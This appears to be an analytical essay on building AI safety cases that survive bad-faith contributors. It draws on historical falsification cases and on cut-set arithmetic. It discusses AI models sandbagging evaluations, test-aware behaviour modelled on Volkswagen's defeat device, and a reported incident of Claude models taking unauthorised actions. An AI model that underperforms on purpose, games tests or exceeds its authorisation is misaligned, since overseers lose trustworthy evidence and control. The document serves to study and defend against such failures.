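# Safety cases that still hold if some of their authors act in bad faith

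## What a safety case is and where dishonesty can enter it

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since about 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting the method to the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the organisation examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator then says yes or no. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A record of good practice is not enough to show this, since a developer can follow every recommended procedure and still build something dangerous.

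Any such case depends on many contributors, meaning every person, team, company or AI system whose work or word it relies on. Reviewers mostly look for these contributors' honest mistakes, but a contributor can also act in bad faith by knowingly fabricating, altering, withholding or slanting what goes into the case. This risk is hard to set aside when developers write the cases for their own products. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can affect the argument in that situation.

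### From nuclear licences to AI risk reports

In 1957 a plutonium-producing pile at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. After the fire, Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Parliament consolidated the law in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. Operators still hold their licences under the 1965 Act, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces a licence condition requiring them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. In its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), ONR asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and for a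 case that is "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose".

Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers are heading towards this, because they tend to argue from tests on a finished model instead of building the case from the start of development. If Feakins and colleagues are right, the case depends mostly on a few late tests and the few people who run them.

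For AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds in *Safety Cases*. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm in any realistic setting (inability), that existing restrictions would stop it (control), that it could cause the harm but reliably will not (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Inability is the simplest, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers were largely relying on it. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the models of that name. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 challenges in stealth and 2 of 11 in situational awareness, which is roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Across all the areas it tested, the company found none of the abilities it counts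 as critical and concluded that the model was "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm".

Since then some companies have begun to publish risk reports, which argue for an estimate of the catastrophic risk their models pose and closely resemble safety cases in form. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's activities as a whole and put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) has a "core argument" made of eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had raised its rating of that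 risk from very low to low. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, commented on the policy behind these reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

### The parts of a case, on a small example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and must show that it cannot carry out one hazardous task, breaking into a water company's control network. The case below is a much shorter version of the template by Goemans and colleagues. Its numbers, here and later, are invented for illustration.

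| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model cannot break into the control network of a water company. |
| Argument step | A break-in requires finding a flaw in the network's software and then exploiting it, so showing that the model fails at the first is enough. |
| Sub-claim | The model cannot find such flaws. |
| Argument step | Forty practice puzzles stand in for real networks. An attacker who solves fewer than 30 percent of them could not find a flaw in a real one. |
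| Lower sub-claim | The model solves fewer than 30 percent of the puzzles. |
| Evidence | The logs of the test and the score. |
| Defeaters | The puzzles may be unlike real networks. The testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. The model may have done badly on purpose. |

Claims become more specific at each level down, until one is narrow enough for evidence to settle it. Argument steps connect each claim to the claims or evidence below it. Goemans and colleagues use two main kinds of step: decomposition, which breaks a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar and easier to measure. Each step depends on a side-claim. The second step in the table holds only if the puzzles are a fair stand-in and 30 percent is the right threshold, and a developer might defend the threshold by having apprentices in computer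 security attempt the same puzzles. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step that connects them. Authors are supposed to list the defeaters they know of and answer them.

The case relies on people being honest about the score, and also when they choose the puzzles, set the threshold and decide which doubts to write down.

### One test score, from design to approval

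Suppose a fair and thorough test would have shown the model solving 19 of the 40 puzzles, or 47.5 percent. That is well over the threshold, so the case should fail.

Dishonesty can first enter through the designer, who picks the puzzles. Goemans and colleagues list one such defeater: evaluators could have incentives to choose tasks the system performs poorly on, possibly because of commercial pressure to release it. In our example, a designer who has watched a trial run replaces three puzzles the model can solve with three it cannot. The model's expected score drops to 16 of 40, or 40 percent, although each puzzle in the new set is still respectable.

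Next a tester runs the model. A model's raw performance usually understates what a determined user could get out of it, so the tester has to draw out its ability with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, supporting software and extra training on worked solutions. This is called elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say testers should continue until false failures disappear and further effort brings little improvement. This tester allows one attempt per puzzle, leaves out the browser and stops early. This removes two more successes, leaving 14, or 35 percent, but the logs are accurate because the model did fail in those runs.

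Grading these puzzles can require judgment, even though each one hides a string of characters that the model either finds or does not. On one puzzle, the model finds the string in a way the designer didn't foresee, and the grader rules that this was not a real solution. That leaves 13 of 40 puzzles solved, or 32.5 percent.

The analyst then excludes two of the solved puzzles, arguing that their solutions may have been in the model's training data. This is a real concern with AI tests, and an honest analyst might well raise it, but the dishonest analyst doesn't also look for failures that a faulty set-up might explain. That leaves 11 solved out of 38, or 28.9 percent, and the model passes.

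Reversing any one of these four moves brings the score back above 30 percent, which helps a reviewer who can examine even one stage properly. But an analyst able to edit the results file could alone have brought the score below 30 percent by changing eight successes to failures, leaving 11 out of 40.

Dishonesty at the last two stages does not require changing the score. Whoever writes up the result can turn "solved 29 percent of these puzzles, with one attempt at each" into "cannot find flaws in software", which extends a result from one set-up to every set-up an attacker might try. At approval, a colleague who remembers the trial run can keep quiet about it. The list of defeaters then lacks its most important entry, and the board sees a case with no serious open doubts. Withholding an objection is probably the hardest of these acts to detect from the documents, because it adds no false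 statement to them.

### From honest error to sabotage

Most of the actions just described could also be innocent, and people who slant a result do not always know they are doing it. The conduct ranges from honest error through motivated reasoning and selective reporting to fabrication and deliberate sabotage. The public bears the same risk in each case, so the distinction matters mainly to the person choosing the checks. Checks that would find a mistake may miss a deliberate falsehood, because a person who means to deceive learns how the checking works and puts the falsehood where nobody will look.

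Ordinary review, in which a second person regrades some answers or redoes the arithmetic, is meant to catch honest errors, but they can still last. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on a large body of contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Its February 2026 risk report had listed such filters among the protections on its most capable models. The company reported the gap itself, which suggests error rather than deceit, but readers in February were relying on the company's word that the filters were working.

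Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of a wanted conclusion without intending to deceive. The grader who disallowed the unforeseen solution may have sincerely thought it a cheat. Redoing the arithmetic will not catch this, because the arithmetic is right, and a second grader from the same team, hoping for the same release date, may well make the same call. Better safeguards are rules that the team fixes before anyone sees a result, and a grader who does not know which outcome the company wants. AI contributors can also engage in motivated reasoning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic named it as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

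Fixed rules do little against a contributor who follows them and then reports selectively. A team could run three sets of puzzles, following the rules each time, and put only the lowest score into the case. An auditor who traced that score back to its log would find everything in order, because the other two scores are not in the case. In the nuclear regulator's terms, every figure in a safety case can be accurate while the case is neither objective nor complete. Only a list of all the tests the team ran would show that scores were left out.

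Fabrication also defeats the list if the fabricator maintains it. The reviewer then needs a record that the fabricator cannot alter, or someone else to rerun the test.

An engineer can defeat even the second run by secretly breaking the tool through which the model sends its commands. Honest testers will then record a false score, and a repeat on the same equipment will reproduce it. The saboteur may also be the model under test. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by an AI system during an evaluation, can produce a false result even when every human behaves well, and checking that the testers recorded the answers correctly will not reveal it. Goemans and colleagues regarded sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024, but they still proposed extra training on correct solutions to bring out abilities that a model might be hiding. They also proposed independent review of the results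 to rule out mistakes in running the test, and a documented search for better prompts and tools to rule out weak elicitation.

Anthropic's February report uses "sabotage" more broadly, to include a model altering the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". That is sensible for estimating harm, but choosing checks requires separating accidental from deliberate changes, so "sabotage" here means only the deliberate kind.

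Even the strongest check does not catch everything the weaker ones catch. Repeating a test protects well against an invented score but is almost useless against a badly chosen set of puzzles, because the second team will get the same misleading result.

### A standard for judging a case

The standard for the whole range is that the conclusion should not rest on the unchecked word of anyone with a reason and an opportunity to mislead. A reason can be a bonus, a shareholding, a deadline, loyalty to a colleague or, for an AI system, a goal that its developers did not intend. A contributor has an opportunity if they could change or withhold something that matters and others would probably not notice. Their word is unchecked if nobody has confirmed it by means outside their control. For example, a log that the tester both writes and stores does not confirm the tester's account. Applying the standard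 to someone does not accuse them of dishonesty. In the example, it applies to the analyst with access to the results file, whether or not that analyst has ever changed an entry.

Published practice often falls short of this, including at a company that accepts the principle. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Two months after the August risk report, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. The reviewers could judge whether the conclusion followed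 from what Anthropic had written, but they could not check its statements against the underlying records, so they still had to take the company's word that those statements were accurate. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and expected different terms for future ones.

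## How safety evidence has been falsified, and what exposed it

Official inquiries outside AI have reconstructed in detail how people came to rely on worthless or false safety evidence. The first case, Nimrod, mostly involved carelessness and is included for comparison with the other three, in which people set out to deceive.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary of the official findings by the consultancy Risktec. The design flaws behind the fire dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. Eighteen months before the crash, the Nimrod's operators had received a finished safety case that was supposed to identify such dangers.

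The British government commissioned a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explains that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the review's main explanation for the failure was a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this had little reason to look hard for hazards.

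When BAE Systems handed over its part, 40 percent of the hazards were still open and 30 percent were unclassified. The hot duct that probably started the fire was among them. A careful reader could have found these gaps in the company's own reports, but Haddon-Cave concluded that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading the reports. The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on a plainly inadequate basis.

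Most of this was incompetence, though not quite all. Haddon-Cave also found that at the 2004 handover meetings BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. This went unnoticed because the others at the meetings were not checking either. It came to light only because of the crash and the inquiry.

### Fire tests on the Grenfell Tower cladding

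On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the new cladding on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, put much of the blame on "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Three manufacturers misled the market, each at a different stage of producing and presenting the safety evidence.

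Arconic made the cladding panels used at Grenfell Tower, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat or have them folded into hanging trays called cassettes, as they were at Grenfell. Apps recounts in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products* that Arconic's French arm fire-tested its products in 2004, and the cassettes did far worse than the riveted panels. The company kept the bad result from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, and from early 2008 it used a BBA certificate to help sell the panels in Britain. The Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from 2005 until after the fire.

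Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, interfered with the fire test itself. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran the test by lighting a fire at the base of a full-size section of wall. A wall containing the Celotex product failed early in 2014. That May the company tested again with fire-resisting boards at critical points in the wall, and the wall passed. The BRE's report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall. The Inquiry found the BRE complicit.

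A third company, Kingspan, relied on a genuine test pass for an earlier version of its product. A wall with its K15 insulation passed in 2005. Kingspan changed K15's composition in 2006, and walls with the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. It kept using the 2005 result to sell K15 for tall buildings, and withdrew that test report only in October 2020, while the Inquiry was hearing evidence.

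The BRE tested products, the BBA and Local Authority Building Control issued certificates that architects and builders relied on, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service monitored certification bodies. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report* lists the first three among the bodies the Inquiry criticised. The certifiers mostly judged the documents that manufacturers chose to send them, so a failed test that a manufacturer left out had no effect on the certificate. The BRE had run failed tests for Celotex and Kingspan, but it reported the results to those companies, which had paid for the tests.

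The fire exposed all this, along with a later inquiry that could compel companies to hand over emails and test records. For Arconic, that was about twelve years after the concealment began.

### An emissions test that cars could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars did well in US emissions tests without the company hiding any results, because software in the cars detected the test. Regulators measured exhaust by running a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described Volkswagen's method in its notice of violation of September 2015. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the laboratory test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

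In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a statement of facts with the Department of Justice. According to that statement, the scheme began in 2006, when supervisors realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limits and appeal to buyers. Sales of the cars began with the 2009 model year. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board were meant to check them, but would have measured the same clean exhaust however often they repeated the laboratory test. Their instruments were accurate and nobody had altered the records.

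The exposure began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Neither group was looking for fraud. In 2014 the team reported that two Volkswagens had emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the roads or the equipment for the Volkswagens' high readings.

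Volkswagen still hid the truth for more than a year, offering technical excuses and then a recall that it presented as a repair. According to the statement of facts, the recall software also used the steering wheel's angle to recognise the test more reliably. California's regulators tested the recalled cars, found that they still polluted too much, and with the EPA declined to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee told the California regulators the truth against his supervisors' instructions, and the company formally admitted it in September. Employees had meanwhile deleted thousands of documents.

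Of the four cases, this is probably the most worrying for AI, because a sandbagging model could fool an honest tester in the same way.

### Earthquake data for the Hamaoka reactors

The Japanese utility Chubu Electric needed to pass safety reviews before restarting two reactors at Hamaoka, in an area where a very large earthquake is expected. It applied to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) for these reviews in 2014 and 2015. The company had to estimate how hard the ground might shake, because engineers design the plant's defences around that figure. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted a maximum of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

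The figure depended partly on computer simulations. Chubu Electric's report, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), submitted in March, describes the procedure the company had promised to follow. For each earthquake scenario, it would simulate the shaking 20 times with different random numbers, average the results, and select the wave closest to the average. The company presented 225 of these "representative waves" to the regulator.

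It actually used two other methods. In the first, which began by 2012 at the latest, it had many sets of 20 simulations made (100 sets, for example) and picked the set whose representative wave suited it. In the second, which began in 2018, staff pooled all the waves, picked one they wanted, and then chose 19 others that made it the closest to the average.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much further the second method can go. Suppose each simulated wave's strength is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The average of an unselected set of 20 waves will usually be close to 100, with a standard deviation of 15/√20, or about 3.4. The lowest average among 100 such sets will typically be about 2.5 of these smaller standard deviations below 100, so the first method gives a representative wave of around 92. The second method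 draws on all 2,000 waves, about 20 of which will be weaker than 65. Staff can therefore pick a wave of 65, add some weaker and some slightly stronger waves, and present a set in which that wave really is the closest to the average.

A regulator who recalculated that set's average would find nothing wrong. The first method is the same kind of selective reporting as in the earlier puzzle example.

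Chubu Electric's report also shows that staff kept waves that fitted under a design curve the company had already set or, in some scenarios, stayed within about 1.1 times that curve. Kamisawa, writing for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, guesses in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) that the aim was to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal. That fits both the selection rule and the timing. The second method followed a May 2018 meeting at which the NRA told the company to take a nearby fault into account and to assume that earthquakes could start closer to the surface. Jiji Press pointed out in *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) that a lower figure could have saved money and construction time.

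The company had several internal checks. Quality-assurance staff compared the review documents with the evidence behind them, and another official gave final approval. In June 2018, after the regulator complained that evidence was repeatedly missing from the documents, the company added a technical expert from outside the team that made the estimates. But a few people chose the waves without writing down their reasons, and they instructed the contractor in meetings and emails rather than in a written specification. No rule required the person approving a document to confirm that anyone had dealt with the expert's comments.

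From August 2018, people inside the department repeatedly said that the documents should describe what the company was actually doing, but nobody changed them. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior management dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021.

A later report went instead to the regulator, the NRA, which received it in February 2025 through a public-interest reporting system under Japan's nuclear law, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). The NRA began questioning the company that May. After the first meeting, staff assured the president that they could explain everything technically, and the company admitted nothing in the next two meetings. On 30 October the NRA asked for the contractor's reports and asked to see the originals. Within four weeks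 the department had told the company's compliance office that those reports revealed the first method and that the department had no reasonable explanation. The contractor had written explicitly on some pages that waves had been swapped. The company told the NRA in December and the public on 5 January 2026.

Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported, citing the NRA's secretariat, that the fraud continued after the hearings began and affected 69 of the 225 sets of data.

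Estimates of the scale have grown. In March the company could confirm the first method in 105 cases and the second in only three, although staff had put the second at 80 in interviews. It could not classify 77 cases. In the other 40 it had reused random numbers from a related simulation, and it said that in some of these the results would otherwise have been inconsistent. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that a committee of outside lawyers found in September that at least 208 of the 225 cases involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment. The remaining 17 had too few records to judge. The committee must therefore have counted at least 23 of the 40 cases of reuse as improper.

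The committee traced the misconduct to pressure from senior management over delays to the restart. Chubu Electric withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. On 26 November the company submitted an improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

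There is still disagreement about what the regulator should do differently. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, cited the lawyers' report to a committee in November. He said it concluded that the company had most feared a cross-check, meaning an analysis run by the NRA itself, and that some of the misconduct would never have happened if the NRA had done cross-checks. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, ruled them out but said the authority was considering making companies keep important data traceable. This account comes from *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, which is not a neutral source but does report the chairman's refusal alongside the demand.

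Traceable data would have helped, since the contractor's reports ended the denials. But traceability relies on the company to create and keep the records, and for 17 cases they were not good enough. A regulator's own simulations would not depend on those records. With the numbers in the example above, a fresh run of 20 waves would almost certainly average between 90 and 110, so a claimed value of 65 would look very odd. Such cross-checks cost more, and they would miss an error in the earthquake model if the regulator and the company used the same one.

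### How many scientists admit to fabrication

The four cases came to light through a crash, a fire, a road test that happened to include affected cars, and an informant. None of these is a reliable way to find falsified evidence, so there are presumably other cases that nobody has found. Asking scientists directly in surveys is another way to estimate how common falsification is.

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined the results of earlier surveys. On average, about 2 percent of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (uncertainty range about 1 to 4.5 percent). In surveys that asked about colleagues, about 14 percent of respondents said they knew of one who had falsified data.

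The 14 percent is not the share of scientists who cheat, because ten people in a department may all know about the same fabricator, and some of what they report may be rumour. The 2 percent is probably too low, since it counts only people willing to admit on a questionnaire to an offence that could end their career. Fanelli found fewer admissions when a survey used the words "fabrication" or "falsification".

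A newer Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), tried to make it safer to confess. Its questions on fabrication and falsification used randomised response, a technique in which chance sometimes dictates the answer, so that no single "yes" is incriminating. In a simple version, each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and tells the truth otherwise. If 4 percent are guilty, about 19.3 percent of answers will be "yes" (16.7 percent from the ones, plus two-thirds of 4 percent). Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the share who are guilty without identifying anyone.

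Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated from 6,813 survey responses that about 4 percent of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and about 4 percent had falsified it. About half reported frequently engaging in at least one questionable practice, a category of milder faults such as poor record-keeping or selective citation.

The technique reduces the fear of confessing, but even a few people who don't follow the instructions can skew the estimate. In the die example, if honest people uncomfortable with saying "yes" lower the share of "yes" answers by one percentage point, the estimate drops from 4 percent to about 2.5 percent. Only about a fifth of the invited researchers took part, and nobody knows whether those with something to hide were more or less likely to answer. The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower than 4 percent.

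These percentages describe academics over years of work, not the chance that a particular test result is false, so they don't apply directly to safety cases. But a large safety case has many contributors. If each of 20 people independently had a 2 percent chance of having ever fabricated data, the chance that at least one had would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. At 4 percent, it would be about 56 percent. Most people who had fabricated data before would presumably not falsify anything in a given safety case, but a reviewer can't safely assume that no contributor ever would.

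The assumption that people falsify evidence independently is also too optimistic. At Volkswagen and Chubu Electric, the people involved worked together under the same pressure from above, and colleagues who knew kept quiet or objected without effect. A survey that counts individuals does not measure this. It probably matters more in safety work than in most academic research, because a whole department can be waiting for the same approval.

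Two other findings seem more likely to carry over. Slanting is far more common than invention, so checks that look only for made-up numbers would miss most of the distortion. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct were less likely to report committing it. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with what Tatsumi quoted about Chubu Electric's fear of a cross-check.

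### Controls that would have had to work

For each case, the last column of the table lists a control that could plausibly have stopped or exposed the problem earlier. More than one might have worked at Hamaoka. Whistleblower protection might have brought out the truth in 2018, and statistical screening might have picked out unusual sets of waves if the regulator had held enough data for comparison.

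| Case | What was wrong with the evidence | What exposed it | Control that would have had to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod, 2001–2006 | Authors assumed the aircraft was safe and left hazards open | Fatal crash and inquiry | An adviser who read the reports and refused to sign |
| Grenfell products, 2005–2017 | Makers hid failed tests, misdescribed a test wall and reused an outdated pass | Fatal fire and inquiry | A full list of tests for certifiers, and an independent record of each wall as built |
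| Volkswagen, 2006–2015 | Cars behaved differently during the test | Road measurements by outside researchers | Tests in conditions the car could not recognise |
| Hamaoka, 2012–2025 | Staff chose the simulations that gave acceptable shaking | A report to the regulator, then the contractor's documents | Simulations run by the regulator, or early access to the contractor's originals |

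## Deciding whose dishonesty the case must withstand

A full list of fire tests would have exposed Arconic only if somebody other than Arconic had kept it. Every control depends on someone's honesty in this way, and no arrangement of checks will help if the developer, the reviewers and the board all lie. The people writing a safety case therefore have to decide whose dishonesty it should withstand before they choose controls.

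Engineers have a method for dealing with machines in which any part might fail, and it applies fairly well to people. The authors list the contributors and mark which claims depend on each one. They then find the smallest groups that could get a false claim accepted, and state how many dishonest contributors the case should withstand, whether they act alone or together.

### Listing the contributors

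The contributors to a safety case far outnumber its authors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, names four authors and two internal reviewers. But the analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

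Few of those hundreds could have changed the conclusion. To shorten the list, the authors can remove anyone whose contributions could all be false without affecting the top claim. By the same test, they can add people whom nobody thinks of as contributors, such as the administrator who can edit the results file or the manager who decides which documents the reviewers receive. The AI model under test and any model that grades its answers also belong on the list.

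### Marking which claims depend on whom

In the earlier example, a developer must show that its model solves fewer than 30 percent of forty practice puzzles. This simplified version has three duties, with one person for each.

| Contributor | What the case takes on their word | How they could get a false result accepted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The logs show the best the model can do | Stop early, or leave out tools that the model needs |
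| Grader | The model failed on most of the puzzles | Mark solved puzzles as failures |
| Reporter | The case includes the score from every run | Leave out the runs in which the model did well |

A real case has many claims, so the authors would draw up a grid with contributors down the side and claims along the top. A contributor whose row is nearly full deserves a close look, even if they are quite junior.

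### Finding the minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a group of contributors who can get a false claim accepted if they are all dishonest, but not if any one of them is honest. The term comes from fault-tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. A case can have several minimal cut sets of different sizes.

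The table above has three minimal sets, each containing one person. The tester and the grader could also cheat together, but that pair is not minimal because either could succeed alone.

Suppose the developer now assigns two people to each duty and has them check each other. This is a form of separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal a falsification. A false result passes only if both testers, both graders or both reporters collude. Each of the three minimal cut sets has two members, so the case survives any one dishonest contributor. It would even survive three if there were one in each pair, but the developer can't count on them being spread out that way. The number of dishonest contributors that a case is sure to survive is one less than the size of its smallest cut set.

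If an administrator can also change the results file after both reporters have signed it, that administrator is a cut set of one. The case can then no longer withstand even one dishonest contributor, despite its six careful checkers. Finding people like this is probably the main benefit of the exercise, since they seldom appear on a chart of who reviews whose work.

The cut sets also depend on which dishonest acts are possible. In the earlier, longer version of the puzzle example, getting below the threshold took either four people each slanting their work slightly or one analyst editing the results file. If the developer locks the file, the smallest group that can do it grows from one person to four. That would be a great improvement if the four had to conspire, but they may not need to if each of them wants the release to go ahead and settles every doubtful call in its favor.

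Hiding a known problem usually takes more people than inventing a result, because everyone who knows about the problem has to keep quiet. More precisely, the cut set contains everyone who knows and could reach a person willing to act. At Hamaoka, people inside the department objected, but only to colleagues who changed nothing. Letting more people see the evidence therefore helps, provided they can take an objection outside the team. Anthropic (2025) let its technical employees in general read the passages it redacted from the public version of its pilot report. A false statement in one of those passages would have stayed hidden only if many people had missed it or kept quiet.

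### What a second person adds

With some invented probabilities, the developer can estimate how much the doubled staff is worth. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, independently of everyone else. With one person per duty, a false result can pass unless all three are honest:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 percent

With two people per duty, both members of a pair must be dishonest, and the chance of that is 0.02², or 0.04 percent. There are three pairs, so the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is:

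1 − (1 − 0.0004)³ ≈ 0.12 percent

Adding three people cuts the risk by a factor of about fifty. The true risk would be a little lower still, because this calculation assumes that two dishonest colleagues always find each other and agree on a story. But an administrator with access to the results file and the same 2 percent chance of dishonesty would bring the risk back up to about 2.1 percent.

Each of these figures is the chance that someone is both willing and able to get a false result accepted. The chance that the developer releases a dangerous model is lower, since the model also has to be dangerous.

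### When everyone is under the same pressure

This result depends mostly on the assumption that people are dishonest independently of one another, which did not hold at Volkswagen or Chubu Electric. Suppose instead that dishonesty comes from shared pressure, and that there is a 4 percent chance that management puts the whole team under severe pressure to release the model. Under that pressure each person has a 50 percent chance of being dishonest, and without it everybody is honest.

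Each person is still dishonest 2 percent of the time on average, but the results are very different. With one person per duty, the risk is:

0.04 × (1 − 0.5³) = 3.5 percent

With two people per duty, a given pair under pressure has a 75 percent chance of including at least one honest member, so the risk is:

0.04 × (1 − 0.75³) ≈ 2.3 percent

Doubling the staff now removes only about a third of the risk. (The figure for one person per duty has dropped from 5.9 to 3.5 percent because the dishonest people now tend to turn up on the same projects, and three of them on one project do no more damage than one.)

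If someone who is not under the pressure repeats the test and catches 80 percent of false results, the 2.3 percent falls to about 0.5 percent.

| Arrangement | Independent dishonesty | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One person per duty | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Two people per duty | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| One person per duty, plus an outside re-test | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Two people per duty, plus an outside re-test | 0.02% | 0.5% |

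Under shared pressure, three insiders and one outsider do better than six insiders. To reach 0.7 percent without the outsider, the developer would need four people for each duty, or twelve in all.

Nobody can measure these inputs precisely, and the chance of severe pressure at a particular company could easily be 40 percent instead of 4. That would multiply every figure in the last column by ten without changing which arrangement is best. How strongly people react to pressure matters more for the choice. If pressure makes each person dishonest only one time in ten, a second person per duty cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, which is more than the re-test achieves, but the second person is almost useless if pressure makes them dishonest nine times in ten.

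The 80 percent is also questionable. A re-tester who reports to the same manager is under the same pressure, and a dishonest reporter can leave out the second result unless the re-tester sends it directly to the decision-maker.

### Separate lines of evidence

Safety engineers have studied the same question about evidence rather than people. A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more lines of evidence, such as a mathematical proof about a program and a long record of testing it. In the early 2000s, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed such arguments and compared the extra leg to a backup component. A backup pump adds little if one power cut stops both pumps, and an extra line of evidence likewise helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the others.

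Suppose the developer in our example backs up the puzzle score with a trial in which hired attackers use the model against a mock network. The score and the trial each have a 5 percent chance of giving false reassurance. If their failures are independent, both will mislead only 0.25 percent of the time. But if 4 of those 5 percentage points come from a manager who controls both pieces of work and wants a particular answer, both will mislead at least 4 percent of the time, and adding the trial lowers the risk of false reassurance by at most one percentage point.

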